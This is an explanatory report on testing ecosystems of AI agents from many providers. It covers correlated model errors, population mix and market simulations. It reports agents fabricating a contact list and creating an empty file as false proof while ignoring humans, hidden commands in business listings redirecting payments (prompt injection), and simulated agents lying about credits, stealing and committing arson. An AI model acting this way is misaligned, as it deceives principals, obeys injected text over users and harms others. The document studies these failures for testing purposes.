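# Simulating AI agent ecosystems built by many providers

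## Why testing each agent separately is not enough

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. To complete a task, it plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process claims, and individuals use them to book travel and shop. An agent's provider is the company that builds or operates it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents from several providers and principals form an ecosystem when they affect one another through a market, a shared service or messages.

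Providers mostly test their own agents, one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, objected that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They were considering a single organisation that controls every agent. When several organisations are involved, nobody who wants to test the whole system can also get access to every agent.

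Suppose shoppers in an online marketplace for household goods use shopping agents from four providers, A to D. Merchants respond through sales agents, which some rent from a provider and others build themselves. The marketplace operator runs search, messaging and payments, and sets the terms of use. One of the shoppers is a hotel chain that uses provider A's agent to buy towels.

Parts of such a market already exist. The company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete a purchase through Mastercard's Agent Pay. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, reports that few of the companies consulted in mid-2026 connect agents to one another by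 design, and that most keep their customer-facing agents on a narrow task. But a merchant who built a sales agent for human customers may find it dealing with another agent without any notice.

### What an agent consists of, and who can see it

The model does the planning. The scaffold is the rest of the software: the standing instructions, the loop that feeds results back to the model, the tools the agent can call (search, payment, a calendar) and the memory where it keeps notes between sessions. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the additions, but the distinction matters little to an outsider, who can see neither. The agent also works from the principal's instructions, such as to buy forty bath towels by Friday for under $600, and from user data (past orders, addresses and the prices the hotel chain has accepted before).

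The table shows who can see each of these in the hotel chain's agent. The entries are based on how such agents usually run, not on a survey, and a contract could change many of them.

| Part of the agent | Provider A | Hotel chain (deploying business) | Marketplace operator | Rival provider | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything, if A trained it; inputs and outputs, if A rents it | Its name, at most | Nothing, unless the terms require disclosure | Nothing | Nothing, but can rent the same model if A names it and it is on sale |
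| Loop and standing instructions | Everything | The settings that A exposes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless A publishes the code |
| Tools | Everything | Those it connects itself | Calls to the marketplace's own tools | Public documentation | Public documentation |
| Memory | Usually everything | What A displays | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Principal's instructions | Usually everything, within the contract | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
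| User data | What the hotel chain passes to the agent | Everything | Orders and messages on the marketplace | Nothing | Nothing |
| Conduct in the market | Its own agents' side | Its own agent's side | Everything on the platform | Encounters with its own agents | What the operator releases |

The operator sees the most behaviour, because every search, message and price passes through its systems, but it sees almost nothing of what produced that behaviour. Provider A can see what produces its own agents' behaviour, but it sees little of how agents behave overall. A rival or a researcher can subscribe to A's agent, if the terms allow, and watch it carry out tasks for them, but they can't learn the hotel chain's instructions or see its records this way.

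Reid and colleagues call this condition cross-organisational opacity. A business cannot inspect the design, settings or running state of the agent it deals with, and each company's logs stay inside that company. Many of the agents in the market probably run on the same few commercial models, but because of this opacity, no merchant or shopper can find out how many unless the marketplace's rules require participants to disclose which model they use.

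### Working parts that fail together

Hammond and colleagues used a small demonstration to show how agents can fail together even when they have the same goal. They trained one version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, further on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which, in their set-up, drivers pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both versions, and each chose what to do. Without the extra training, the models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised versions failed in 31 of 40 because together they did not clear a path.

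Each version had learned a rule that works when every driver follows it, and checking either one against its own rulebook would have found no problem. But the experiment is small, the models are old, and the researchers picked two rules that were bound to clash, so 31 in 40 is not an estimate of how often real agents get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to remove many such failures, but they still see a danger where agents must act in a split second or where communication costs too much. Stronger models could also fail this way, because a more capable driver would follow its own rule more reliably.

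Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes the problems that build up when many companies make parts for the same agents. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Tool-space interference occurs when tools or agents that are reasonable by themselves make the whole system less effective when used together. The agents may take more steps to finish a task, cost more to run, recover badly from errors or fail outright.

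Microsoft's researchers illustrate the problem with Magentic-One, their team of agents, and GitHub, the site where programmers store shared code. The team can already reach GitHub through a web browser or by typed commands. Adding an agent with GitHub's MCP tools creates a third route. The team then has to choose a route at every step, and the routes don't share their state. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser leaves the command line on the old one, and permission granted to the MCP tool does not carry over to the browser. Any one of these agents might finish the job efficiently alone, so testing them separately could miss these problems.

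The example is an argument rather than a measurement, but Microsoft supported it with a survey of 1,470 MCP servers (packages of tools) from two public registries. The researchers launched each server, listed its tools and had GPT-4.1 call them where possible.

- They found name collisions among 775 tools. The commonest name was "search", which 32 different servers used. Some agent software stops with an error when two tools share a name, and other software adds a prefix to tell them apart.
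- Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256 and the next ten more than 100 each. OpenAI capped developers at 128 tools at the time and advised fewer than 20.
- Half of the tools they could call returned 98 tokens (word fragments) or fewer. One returned 557,766 on average, more than GPT-5 could take in at once.
- Of 5,983 results that carried no error flag, GPT-4.1 judged 3,536, or 59 per cent, to be errors all the same. One search tool failed with the message "error: job".

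These figures are from 2025, and the error count relies on one model's judgement. The researchers also couldn't run the tools on many popular servers, which required a login. The main limitation is that the survey counted conditions under which tools could interfere with each other, but didn't test pairs of tools together to measure how often they did. Still, most of the problems depend on which other tools a tool is used alongside. A tool named "search" works well on its own, but a shopping agent could confuse two tools with that name if one searches the marketplace and the other searches the hotel chain's own stock list.

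In a market, the parties also want different things. Reid and colleagues describe how one seller's small price cut could send a whole population of shopping agents to that seller at once. The seller raises its price in response, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats, even though every agent has done what its principal asked. Sellers' agents can also fail customers in less visible ways. As evidence from a real market, Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after they adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no channel for making agreements. These algorithms were not language models, but a test of one station's software would have shown only that it set prices profitably, as its owner wished.

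### Who can test what: three tiers

How far anyone can test for such failures depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that any two interacting agents must follow.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent, as the marketplace operator does with its own agents for search, fraud checks and refunds. The operator can therefore run all its agents together for many rounds in a closed copy of the system, set up exactly as it means to deploy them. It can start with a few agents and a few permitted actions, then add more. It can also deliberately remove an agent, delay a reply, corrupt a message or return contradictory results. This testing takes many runs, because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and every test needs repeating because the same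 starting point can lead to different outcomes.

Under **federated governance**, several organisations deploy agents under rules they negotiate themselves or accept from a mediator. The marketplace as a whole falls into this category. The joint evaluation gap arises here, meaning that no single participant can evaluate the combined system, because it contains agents that the participant can't inspect or load into a test environment. Reid and colleagues group the remedies by who can apply them.

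The hotel chain, or provider A on its behalf, can build plausible counterparts and test its agent against them. Copies of its own agent are a suggested fallback, though rated well below a test with the real counterparts. The driving experiment gives a reason for caution about using copies. Two copies of the American-trained model would both have pulled to the right, so the tester would have seen no problem.

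The marketplace's terms can require every participant to join in testing the real agents together. They can also define terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment", since two agents may fill in the same form but interpret it differently. The marketplace operator can provide a shared test environment and watch the live market for patterns that no single participant can see. The requirement to test matters because sellers gain and customers pay more when sellers' agents drift into high prices, so sellers have little reason to look for the problem themselves.

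In **open environments**, no common rules bind the agents. The same marketplace is partly an open environment whenever a shopper's agent, run at home, uses the ordinary web page as a human customer would. The merchant cannot tell whose agent it is, or whether it is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as potentially hostile. A merchant can narrow its own agent's tools and goals, cap what it may spend or do in an hour, and hire people to play a malicious customer. These measures don't establish how unfamiliar agents will behave, and test results soon go out of date. An agent that passed its tests against a handful of others may face dozens six months later, all competing for the same scarce goods.

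Most of the other remedies for open environments need collective action by standards bodies, governments or coalitions of companies. These remedies include identities that tie each agent to an accountable person, shared incident reports, and a way to halt a failure spreading across several platforms. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues found that the technical standards for agent identity were mature, but they found no widely trusted body that issues identities.

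### What a simulation has to replace

Anyone testing the marketplace without the providers' help has to fill the gaps in the table with stand-ins, meaning anything that replaces a real agent or a real user in a test. The hidden parts are the model, the scaffold, and the users with their data, and a good stand-in for one doesn't supply the others.

The model is often the easiest to replace, because many providers build on models that anyone can rent. The tester still has to know which models they use, and in what proportions. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Different models therefore already tend to make the same errors, and agents that share a model presumably do so more often. A simulation that runs all four shopping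 agents on a single model may overestimate how often they go wrong together, while a simulation with four unrelated models may underestimate this if providers A to D all rent the same one.

Whether a model's error persists can depend on its scaffold. In mid-2025 four agents, among them OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. According to Reid and colleagues, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. The invention came from a model, but it lasted because the agents had stored files and persistent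 memory, which the same models would not have had in a bare chat.

Users are harder still to imitate, because they can intervene after giving an instruction. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose agent spends several days negotiating for server hardware. Midway, the person in charge notices that the spending limit should have been $10,000, not $20,000, and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A simulation in which the user sets one budget and never changes it will not reveal this failure, however faithfully it reproduces the model and the scaffold.

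## Deciding what to test and which agents to include

No simulation can reproduce the whole marketplace, so a tester has to choose what to leave out. That choice depends on which failure is being tested, so the first step is to write down the failure and its causes. Reid and colleagues distinguish a risk factor (a condition that makes a failure more likely), a failure mode (the specific way the system goes wrong) and the mechanism by which the risk factor leads to the failure mode.

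For the marketplace, the risk factor might be that most shopping agents run on the same model. The mechanism is that when one merchant cuts the price of towels, they all choose that merchant within minutes. The failure mode is that the merchant accepts far more orders than it can fill. A test of this needs real models in realistic proportions, because the agents' shared preferences cause the failure, but it doesn't need the hotel chain's addresses or payment details. The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a tenth of orders going unfilled, since almost any simulated market will produce something odd.

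### What each kind of failure depends on

The table compares four kinds of failure. Its entries follow from how agents work, not from experiments that removed one part at a time.

| Failure | Real model? | Real scaffold? | Real user data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched protocols or conventions | Only if the model interprets the message or learned the convention | Yes | No, invented orders will do |
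| Many agents acting alike | Yes, in realistic proportions | Preferably, because it can make agents more or less alike | No, but users' requests must vary realistically |
| Strategic behaviour, such as price collusion | Yes, for every party whose strategy is in doubt | At least the memory and the pricing tools | Realistic goals and demand |
| Leaks of private data | Yes | Yes | Invented records can reveal a leak, but not how often real ones would escape |

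A mismatch between agents often comes from the scaffold, the software that writes and reads their messages. In that case, running the real scaffold with a cheap model may be enough to show that a merchant's agent reads "Friday" as the dispatch date when the shopper's agent means the delivery date. But if the mismatch comes from conventions the models learned in training, the test needs the real models too. The clash between American and Indian driving rules in Hammond and colleagues' experiment, for example, would disappear if a tester swapped in other models.

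When agents act alike, the choice of model directly affects the result. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that market shares for the same set of products differ greatly from model to model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence from Allouah and colleagues that updating a model can also shift market shares substantially. The test also needs varied shoppers, because the agents will look more alike than they are if every simulated shopper asks for forty bath towels under $600.

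Sellers can collude tacitly, keeping prices high without any agreement. This usually takes many rounds, and each seller's agent must remember how its rivals responded. Running real models for that long is expensive, so some researchers replace one side of the market with a formula. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), the buyer's agent scores each product as 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + a bias term, and products with higher scores are more likely to sell. The bonuses for a product's position on the page add up to 1.30, while quality and price together move the score by only about 0.15. The paper bases these biases on earlier experiments with language models. Such a simulation can show what sellers would gain from a buyer with those biases, but not whether provider A's next agent will have them.

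Leaks depend on all three hidden parts. Suppose the hotel chain paid $17 a towel last year and a sales agent asks what it usually pays. Whether the shopping agent reveals the price depends on the model's judgement, on whether the scaffold gave the model the old invoice, and on any filter that checks outgoing messages. A tester can plant an invented price in the agent's memory and search every message and tool call for it. This is safer than using real records and makes a leak easy to spot. But it won't detect a leak in which several harmless-looking facts together identify a customer.

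### Estimating the population mix

The population mix is the share of each model, scaffold and version among the agents in an ecosystem. Nobody publishes it for a market like this one, so a tester has to piece it together.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 13 enterprise platforms and 5 browser agents. This edition was still on the Index's website in June 2026. Nearly all of the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the large American AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. A tester who uses those three model families therefore covers most of the models behind the listed products.

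The scaffolds are much harder to obtain. Twenty-three of the 30 products are fully closed, and seven publish the code of their framework or harness. Twenty support MCP, the standard for connecting tools. Only six, all enterprise platforms, support Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. You also can't always tell which model a product uses, because nine agents let the customer choose between several companies' models.

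As a guide to the marketplace, the Index has several blind spots:

- It counts products, not use. ChatGPT and a little-used enterprise tool each count as one.
- It excludes agents built for a single domain and those that companies keep internal. A shopping-only agent would not qualify, and nor would a sales agent that a merchant built for itself.
- It misses newcomers. OpenClaw, an agent that people can run without any company's approval, drew wide attention in early 2026, after the cut-off. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents of this kind are starting to turn up as "users" of companies' customer services.
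- It relies on what providers disclose. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of 1,350 fields, and for 135 of the 240 fields on safety. Only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments on their entries.

Usage statistics would supply the missing weights, but the public ones don't measure what is needed. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62 per cent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. The survey doesn't show which agents they used, or whether those agents ever met another company's. Companies that resell access to many models can count traffic by model, but they miss every provider that buys access directly. They also count the amount of text processed, so one coding agent that runs all night could outweigh thousands of small tasks such as ordering towels. Providers could fill much of this gap by sharing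 their private usage data.

Directories and registries list existing agents and tools. One directory that Staufer and colleagues consulted has more than 600 "agentic" systems, but their own search produced 95 candidates, 30 of which met their criteria. Registries of tools, such as the two that Microsoft surveyed, help a tester find tools with clashing names, but they don't show which agents call each tool.

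The marketplace operator could count the agents in its own logs, but it would miss many of them. Only seven of the 30 indexed agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses, while six explicitly present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. If the operator counts only the agents it can identify, it will underestimate the total and overestimate the share that comes from providers that are open about their traffic.

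At best, a tester can get a range from all this. For the marketplace, it makes sense to run one version with the shopping agents spread evenly over the three model families and another in which one family dominates. If the results differ, the mix is worth estimating more precisely.

### Why the mix matters

Suppose ten shopping agents each fall for a certain kind of fraudulent listing 5 per cent of the time, and the marketplace can cope with up to five such errors at once. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* agents err is C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of ten. Adding this up for *k* from 6 to 10 gives a chance of about 3 in a million that the marketplace can't cope. If the agents are identical and always err together, the chance is 1 in 20, or about 18,000 times higher. Testing any one agent alone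 would give the same 5 per cent error rate in both cases.

Now suppose that five agents run on one model and five on another. Agents on the same model always err together, and the two models err independently. Six or more agents then fail only when both models err, which happens 1 time in 400. If one agent switches models, the split becomes six to four and an error in the larger group is enough, so the chance goes back to 1 in 20. A simulation that assigns one agent to the wrong model can therefore misestimate the chance of failure by a factor of twenty.

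Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model for this, assumes that some listings are harder than others for every agent. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means errors always coincide, a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' errors makes the chance of six or more errors about 1 in 400. A correlation of 0.4 makes it about 1 in 37. Even a weak correlation makes an estimate that assumes independence badly wrong.

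### How far different models err together

The figure of 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 71 models on one leaderboard, where picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten answers to choose from, agreement was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

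Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). With language models, around 20 per cent got none. Employers want some of this agreement, since a weak applicant should fail everywhere, but the result also shows that 20 separate choices of model can bring little variety.

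Newer models' errors are still correlated. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the agreement expected from each model's error rate and from how popular each wrong answer was among the other models. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. These numbers look low partly because the correction removes some of the agreement on wrong answers that many models choose. That agreement still matters to someone testing a market, where a fraudulent listing might fool every model.

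Tieman and Markou's method could also help a tester choose models. They measured how well pairs of responses to unrelated, open-ended prompts compressed together, since texts that share more patterns compress better. Models whose responses differed more on this measure shared fewer errors, whereas differences in meaning alone were not a useful predictor. The method needs only the models' outputs. But Tieman and Markou tested models without scaffolds, and they leave open whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group of agents more robust.

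Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, looked at what correlation does to a group. Ten copies of a small Llama model traded on which of two answers was true. Their market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent of a single copy. To explain this, Begin and colleagues calculate how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

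N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Across four families of small open models, the correlation between two agents' errors (ρ) was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. At those correlations, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ.

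Scaffolds can change these numbers. When Begin and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44 although the model stayed the same. Four shopping agents that use the same model may therefore be less alike than four copies of it without scaffolds. The questions came from a benchmark of popular misconceptions, which may have made the correlations higher than they would be on other questions.

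Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation comes from the method. Spiro subtracts the outcome (0 or 1) from each forecast, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no particular blind spot.

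Programming gives a more practical measure. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain possible with independent errors. Groups built from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent of that possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

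For shopping, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared brand recommendations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The two often picked different brands, with an overlap of only 0.35 on the Jaccard index (the brands both picked as a share of all brands either picked). But when both left out a brand, they had the same type of failure 95.1 per cent of the time, mostly that neither had found the brand at all. A tester who looked only at the agents' purchases would conclude that they were quite different, and might not notice that both had failed to find the same small towel maker.

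*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) provides a small counter-example, in which a Gemini and a Qwen model had to report hazard codes for chemical substances. Independent errors would have produced about three joint failures, and there were none. But one model failed on only one of the seven substances and the other on three, so there was a 4 in 7 chance that their failures would fall on different substances by luck. The paper calls this weak evidence.

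Most of these experiments tested models on questions with known answers, not complete agents in a market, so a tester can't use 0.40 directly in a simulation. But the results do rule out assuming that agents are independent just because different companies built them.

### Choosing among the combinations

Two hotels may send the same provider's agent to the same merchant, so the count of possible groups should include copies of the same agent. With copies included, *n* kinds of agent form *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 triples. Twelve kinds give 78 pairs and 364 triples. If two versions of each are in use, there are 300 pairs and 2,600 triples. A market of ten agents drawn from the original twelve kinds could have 352,716 line-ups, each needing several runs.

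Testers can reduce the number of combinations by drawing them at random, in proportion to how often the agents probably meet. This suits failures that depend on the whole population, such as many agents rushing to one merchant, and it spends the most effort on common encounters. However, it will often miss rare ones. If an agent takes part in 1 encounter in 100, a sample of 100 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. Any error in the estimated mix of agents will also skew the sample.

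Mismatched conventions usually need only two parties, so the tester can aim to include every pair at least once, much as software testers do with combinations of settings. Each triple contains three pairs, and 24 well-chosen triples are enough to cover every pair of the twelve agents. Twelve more tests cover each agent meeting a copy of itself. That leaves 196 of the 220 triples of different agents untested, so this plan will probably miss a failure that occurs only when three particular agents meet. A third agent might also hide a clash between the other two, for example by completing the order before they get stuck.

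Tests for collusion should use a realistic number of sellers, because two sellers may keep prices high where a third would undercut them. For leaks, it makes sense to choose the most inquisitive or hostile counterpart, even if it is rare. In any of these tests, testers can save many runs by grouping agents that share a model or protocol and testing one from each group, but this assumes that differences in the agents' hidden scaffolds don't affect the results. Testers should publish the combinations they left out along with the results, so that readers don't assume those combinations are safe.

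### Five approaches

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for test environments that contain a realistic number of agents and capture how the most advanced ones behave. It treats these aims as a trade-off. What a tester can achieve also depends on how much providers are willing to contribute. The table orders the approaches by how much they require from providers, from least to most. A proxy agent imitates one particular closed agent. A reference agent is a published, fixed agent that every provider can test its own agents against. A shared testbed is a monitored environment that runs several providers' own agents together.

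| Approach | What it needs from providers | What is real | Failures it suits | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with rented models | Models on sale to anyone | The models | Agents acting alike, and strategic behaviour under assumed goals | The providers' scaffolds and users |
| Proxy agents and simulated users | Terms that let outsiders observe the product | The observed behaviour that the tester copies | Failures that depend on one agent's known habits | Behaviour that the tester never observed |
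| Published reference agents | Each provider runs its own agent against them and reports the results | One side of each encounter | Mismatched conventions, and leaks of planted data | Encounters between two providers' real agents |
| Joint tests in a shared testbed | Working agents that run where others can watch their conduct | Models and scaffolds | All four kinds, on a limited scale | Real users and the size of the live market |
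| Shared data | Records of real encounters, usage and incidents | Everything, but only after the event | Failures that have already begun, and checks on the other approaches | The chance to try a situation before it happens |

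## Building the simulation from models anyone can rent

A tester who can't get the providers' agents can still rent the models behind many of them, and the providers don't have to agree to anything beyond selling access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge by the amount of text their models process, and several companies publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), which anyone can download and run. The tester puts the same scaffold around each model, gives every agent a principal and a goal, and lets the agents deal with one another in a simulated market.

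### Setting up a run

The tester starts with the environment, the software in which the agents act. For the towel market, it has to hold a catalogue, answer searches, pass on messages and move money. It should also enforce the rules itself. If a shopping agent has $600, the environment should block a $700 payment, whatever the agent claims about its budget. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built on this principle. Agents there can vote only at the town hall, and the software blocks any attempt to vote elsewhere.

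Each agent then needs a role and a goal that the tester can score, such as buying forty bath towels by Friday at the lowest price. The wording of the instructions can cause the behavior being studied. In the simulated town, the instructions told every agent that it could gain influence by asserting dominance. They listed punching and intimidation alongside kissing and hugging, then warned that violence was criminal. The role of "conflict mediator" called for physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could. An assault in this town therefore doesn't show that an agent would have been violent without these instructions. A second set of runs without these lines would show how much they affected the agents' behavior.

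Every agent should get the same tools and the same kinds of memory, or the tester will struggle to tell whether differences in behavior come from the models or from their tools and memory. How much memory the agents need depends on the failure being tested for. An agent that buys towels once doesn't need to remember earlier sessions, but agents in a test for collusion do. Agents in the simulated town have a dated record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships.

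Next, the tester assigns a model to each agent, in proportions based on the estimated population mix. If Claude always plays the hotel chain and Gemini always plays the merchant, no number of runs can separate the effect of the model from that of the role. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, avoided this by dividing their characters into equal groups, giving each group a different model and rotating the models between runs. They also kept each model's name out of its instructions. Akkil and colleagues told every agent which model powered it, and an agent told that it is Claude may act the way it has learned that Claude acts.

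The log should contain every message, tool call and memory entry, along with the exact name and settings of each model. It should also include an independent record of the facts, such as who paid whom. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, search their logs for deception, then checked what it flagged against the town's accounts. In the town with mixed models, only 12 of the 28 flags were confirmed, while nine could not be checked and seven were wrong. Some of the wrong flags were for truthful reports of a theft or a fire.

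The tester also needs control runs in which a single model plays every role, to tell whether mixing models caused an effect. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes such a comparison. Groups of three agents running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote research proposals on 20 topics, 50 times per topic. The control groups had the same structure and topics but ran on DeepSeek-V3 alone. With only that control, a difference could come from mixing models or just from using GPT-4o and Claude. Distinguishing these explanations requires a single-model control for each model in the mixture.

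Finally, the tester has to run every version of the simulation several times, including the controls.

### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source market from Microsoft in which agents act for both customers and businesses. Each agent is a separate program that registers with a central server, requests the list of available actions and then carries them out. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, paying and collecting new messages. Because agents look up the available actions while running, a researcher can add refunds or reviews without rebuilding the agents.

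The customers and businesses are invented. One version of the market has Mexican restaurants and the other has contractors. A customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and the customer's agent must find out which businesses offer them and at what price. The business agents don't know the customer's budget. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

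Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. V is what a full match is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $10 on average, an agent that pays $9 for a full match gains $11, but one that pays $9 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $9. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

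The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models, running each experiment five times. For comparison, they calculated what customers would get by following simple rules, such as always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, and by making the best possible choices.

With an ordinary keyword search, the agents running on commercial models beat that cheapest-restaurant rule, which ignores the extras. When the search tool returned the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Much of the loss therefore came from trouble finding suitable businesses rather than from dealing with them.

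Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them.

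In tests with three identical businesses, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times (60 per cent against 13.3 per cent) in the least biased result, from GPT-4.1 among the contractors. In such a market, a business could gain more by responding faster than by improving its products.

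The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, from fake awards to hidden commands telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two of the open models to send every payment to the manipulator.

In this simplified market, agents don't learn from earlier purchases, businesses can't approach customers, and customers get no value from a near match. All the agents use the same basic scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The results are reported separately for each model, so readers can compare a market of GPT-4.1 buyers with one of Claude buyers but can't see what happens when both shop in the same market.

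### Emergence World and its successor

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, did put models from different companies in the same simulated town. In May 2026, they reported on five copies of the town, each with ten agents and run for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The agents had more than 120 tools, live news and weather, and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. They had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out.

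The table's figures come from the paper, except the number of crimes in the Grok town, which comes from Fortune (2026), and the number in the Gemini town, which comes from Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. "Confirmed deceptions" are those supported by evidence in the town's records.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
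|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The finding that drew the most attention was about Claude. According to Verdict, the company said that Claude agents stole and intimidated others in the mixed town, although they had obeyed the rules in their own town. The paper records only 3 crimes in 8,168 actions (0.04 per cent) by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. One of them, Kade, whose role was to take risks that others avoided, committed all three. Two were thefts and the third was apparently a punch. The paper doesn't count intimidation as a crime, so its crime figures can't confirm or rule out the claim about intimidation.

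Kade had the same role in the all-Claude town and committed no crimes there, so the role alone doesn't explain the difference. But three acts by one agent in one run could easily be chance. Claude agents also told fewer confirmed lies in the mixed town. In the all-Claude town they told 18, mostly claiming to have no credits while holding some. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have told three or four, but they told none of the 12 confirmed lies there.

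Grok's record changed far more. Its agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the norms of the surrounding agents, which they call a low-violation majority, restrained the Grok agents. Elsewhere, they describe the Claude pair in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes there. The comparison between towns is also uneven, because the all-Grok town lasted only four days and each model in the mixed town kept the same two or three roles throughout. Rotating the models through the roles would have solved the second problem.

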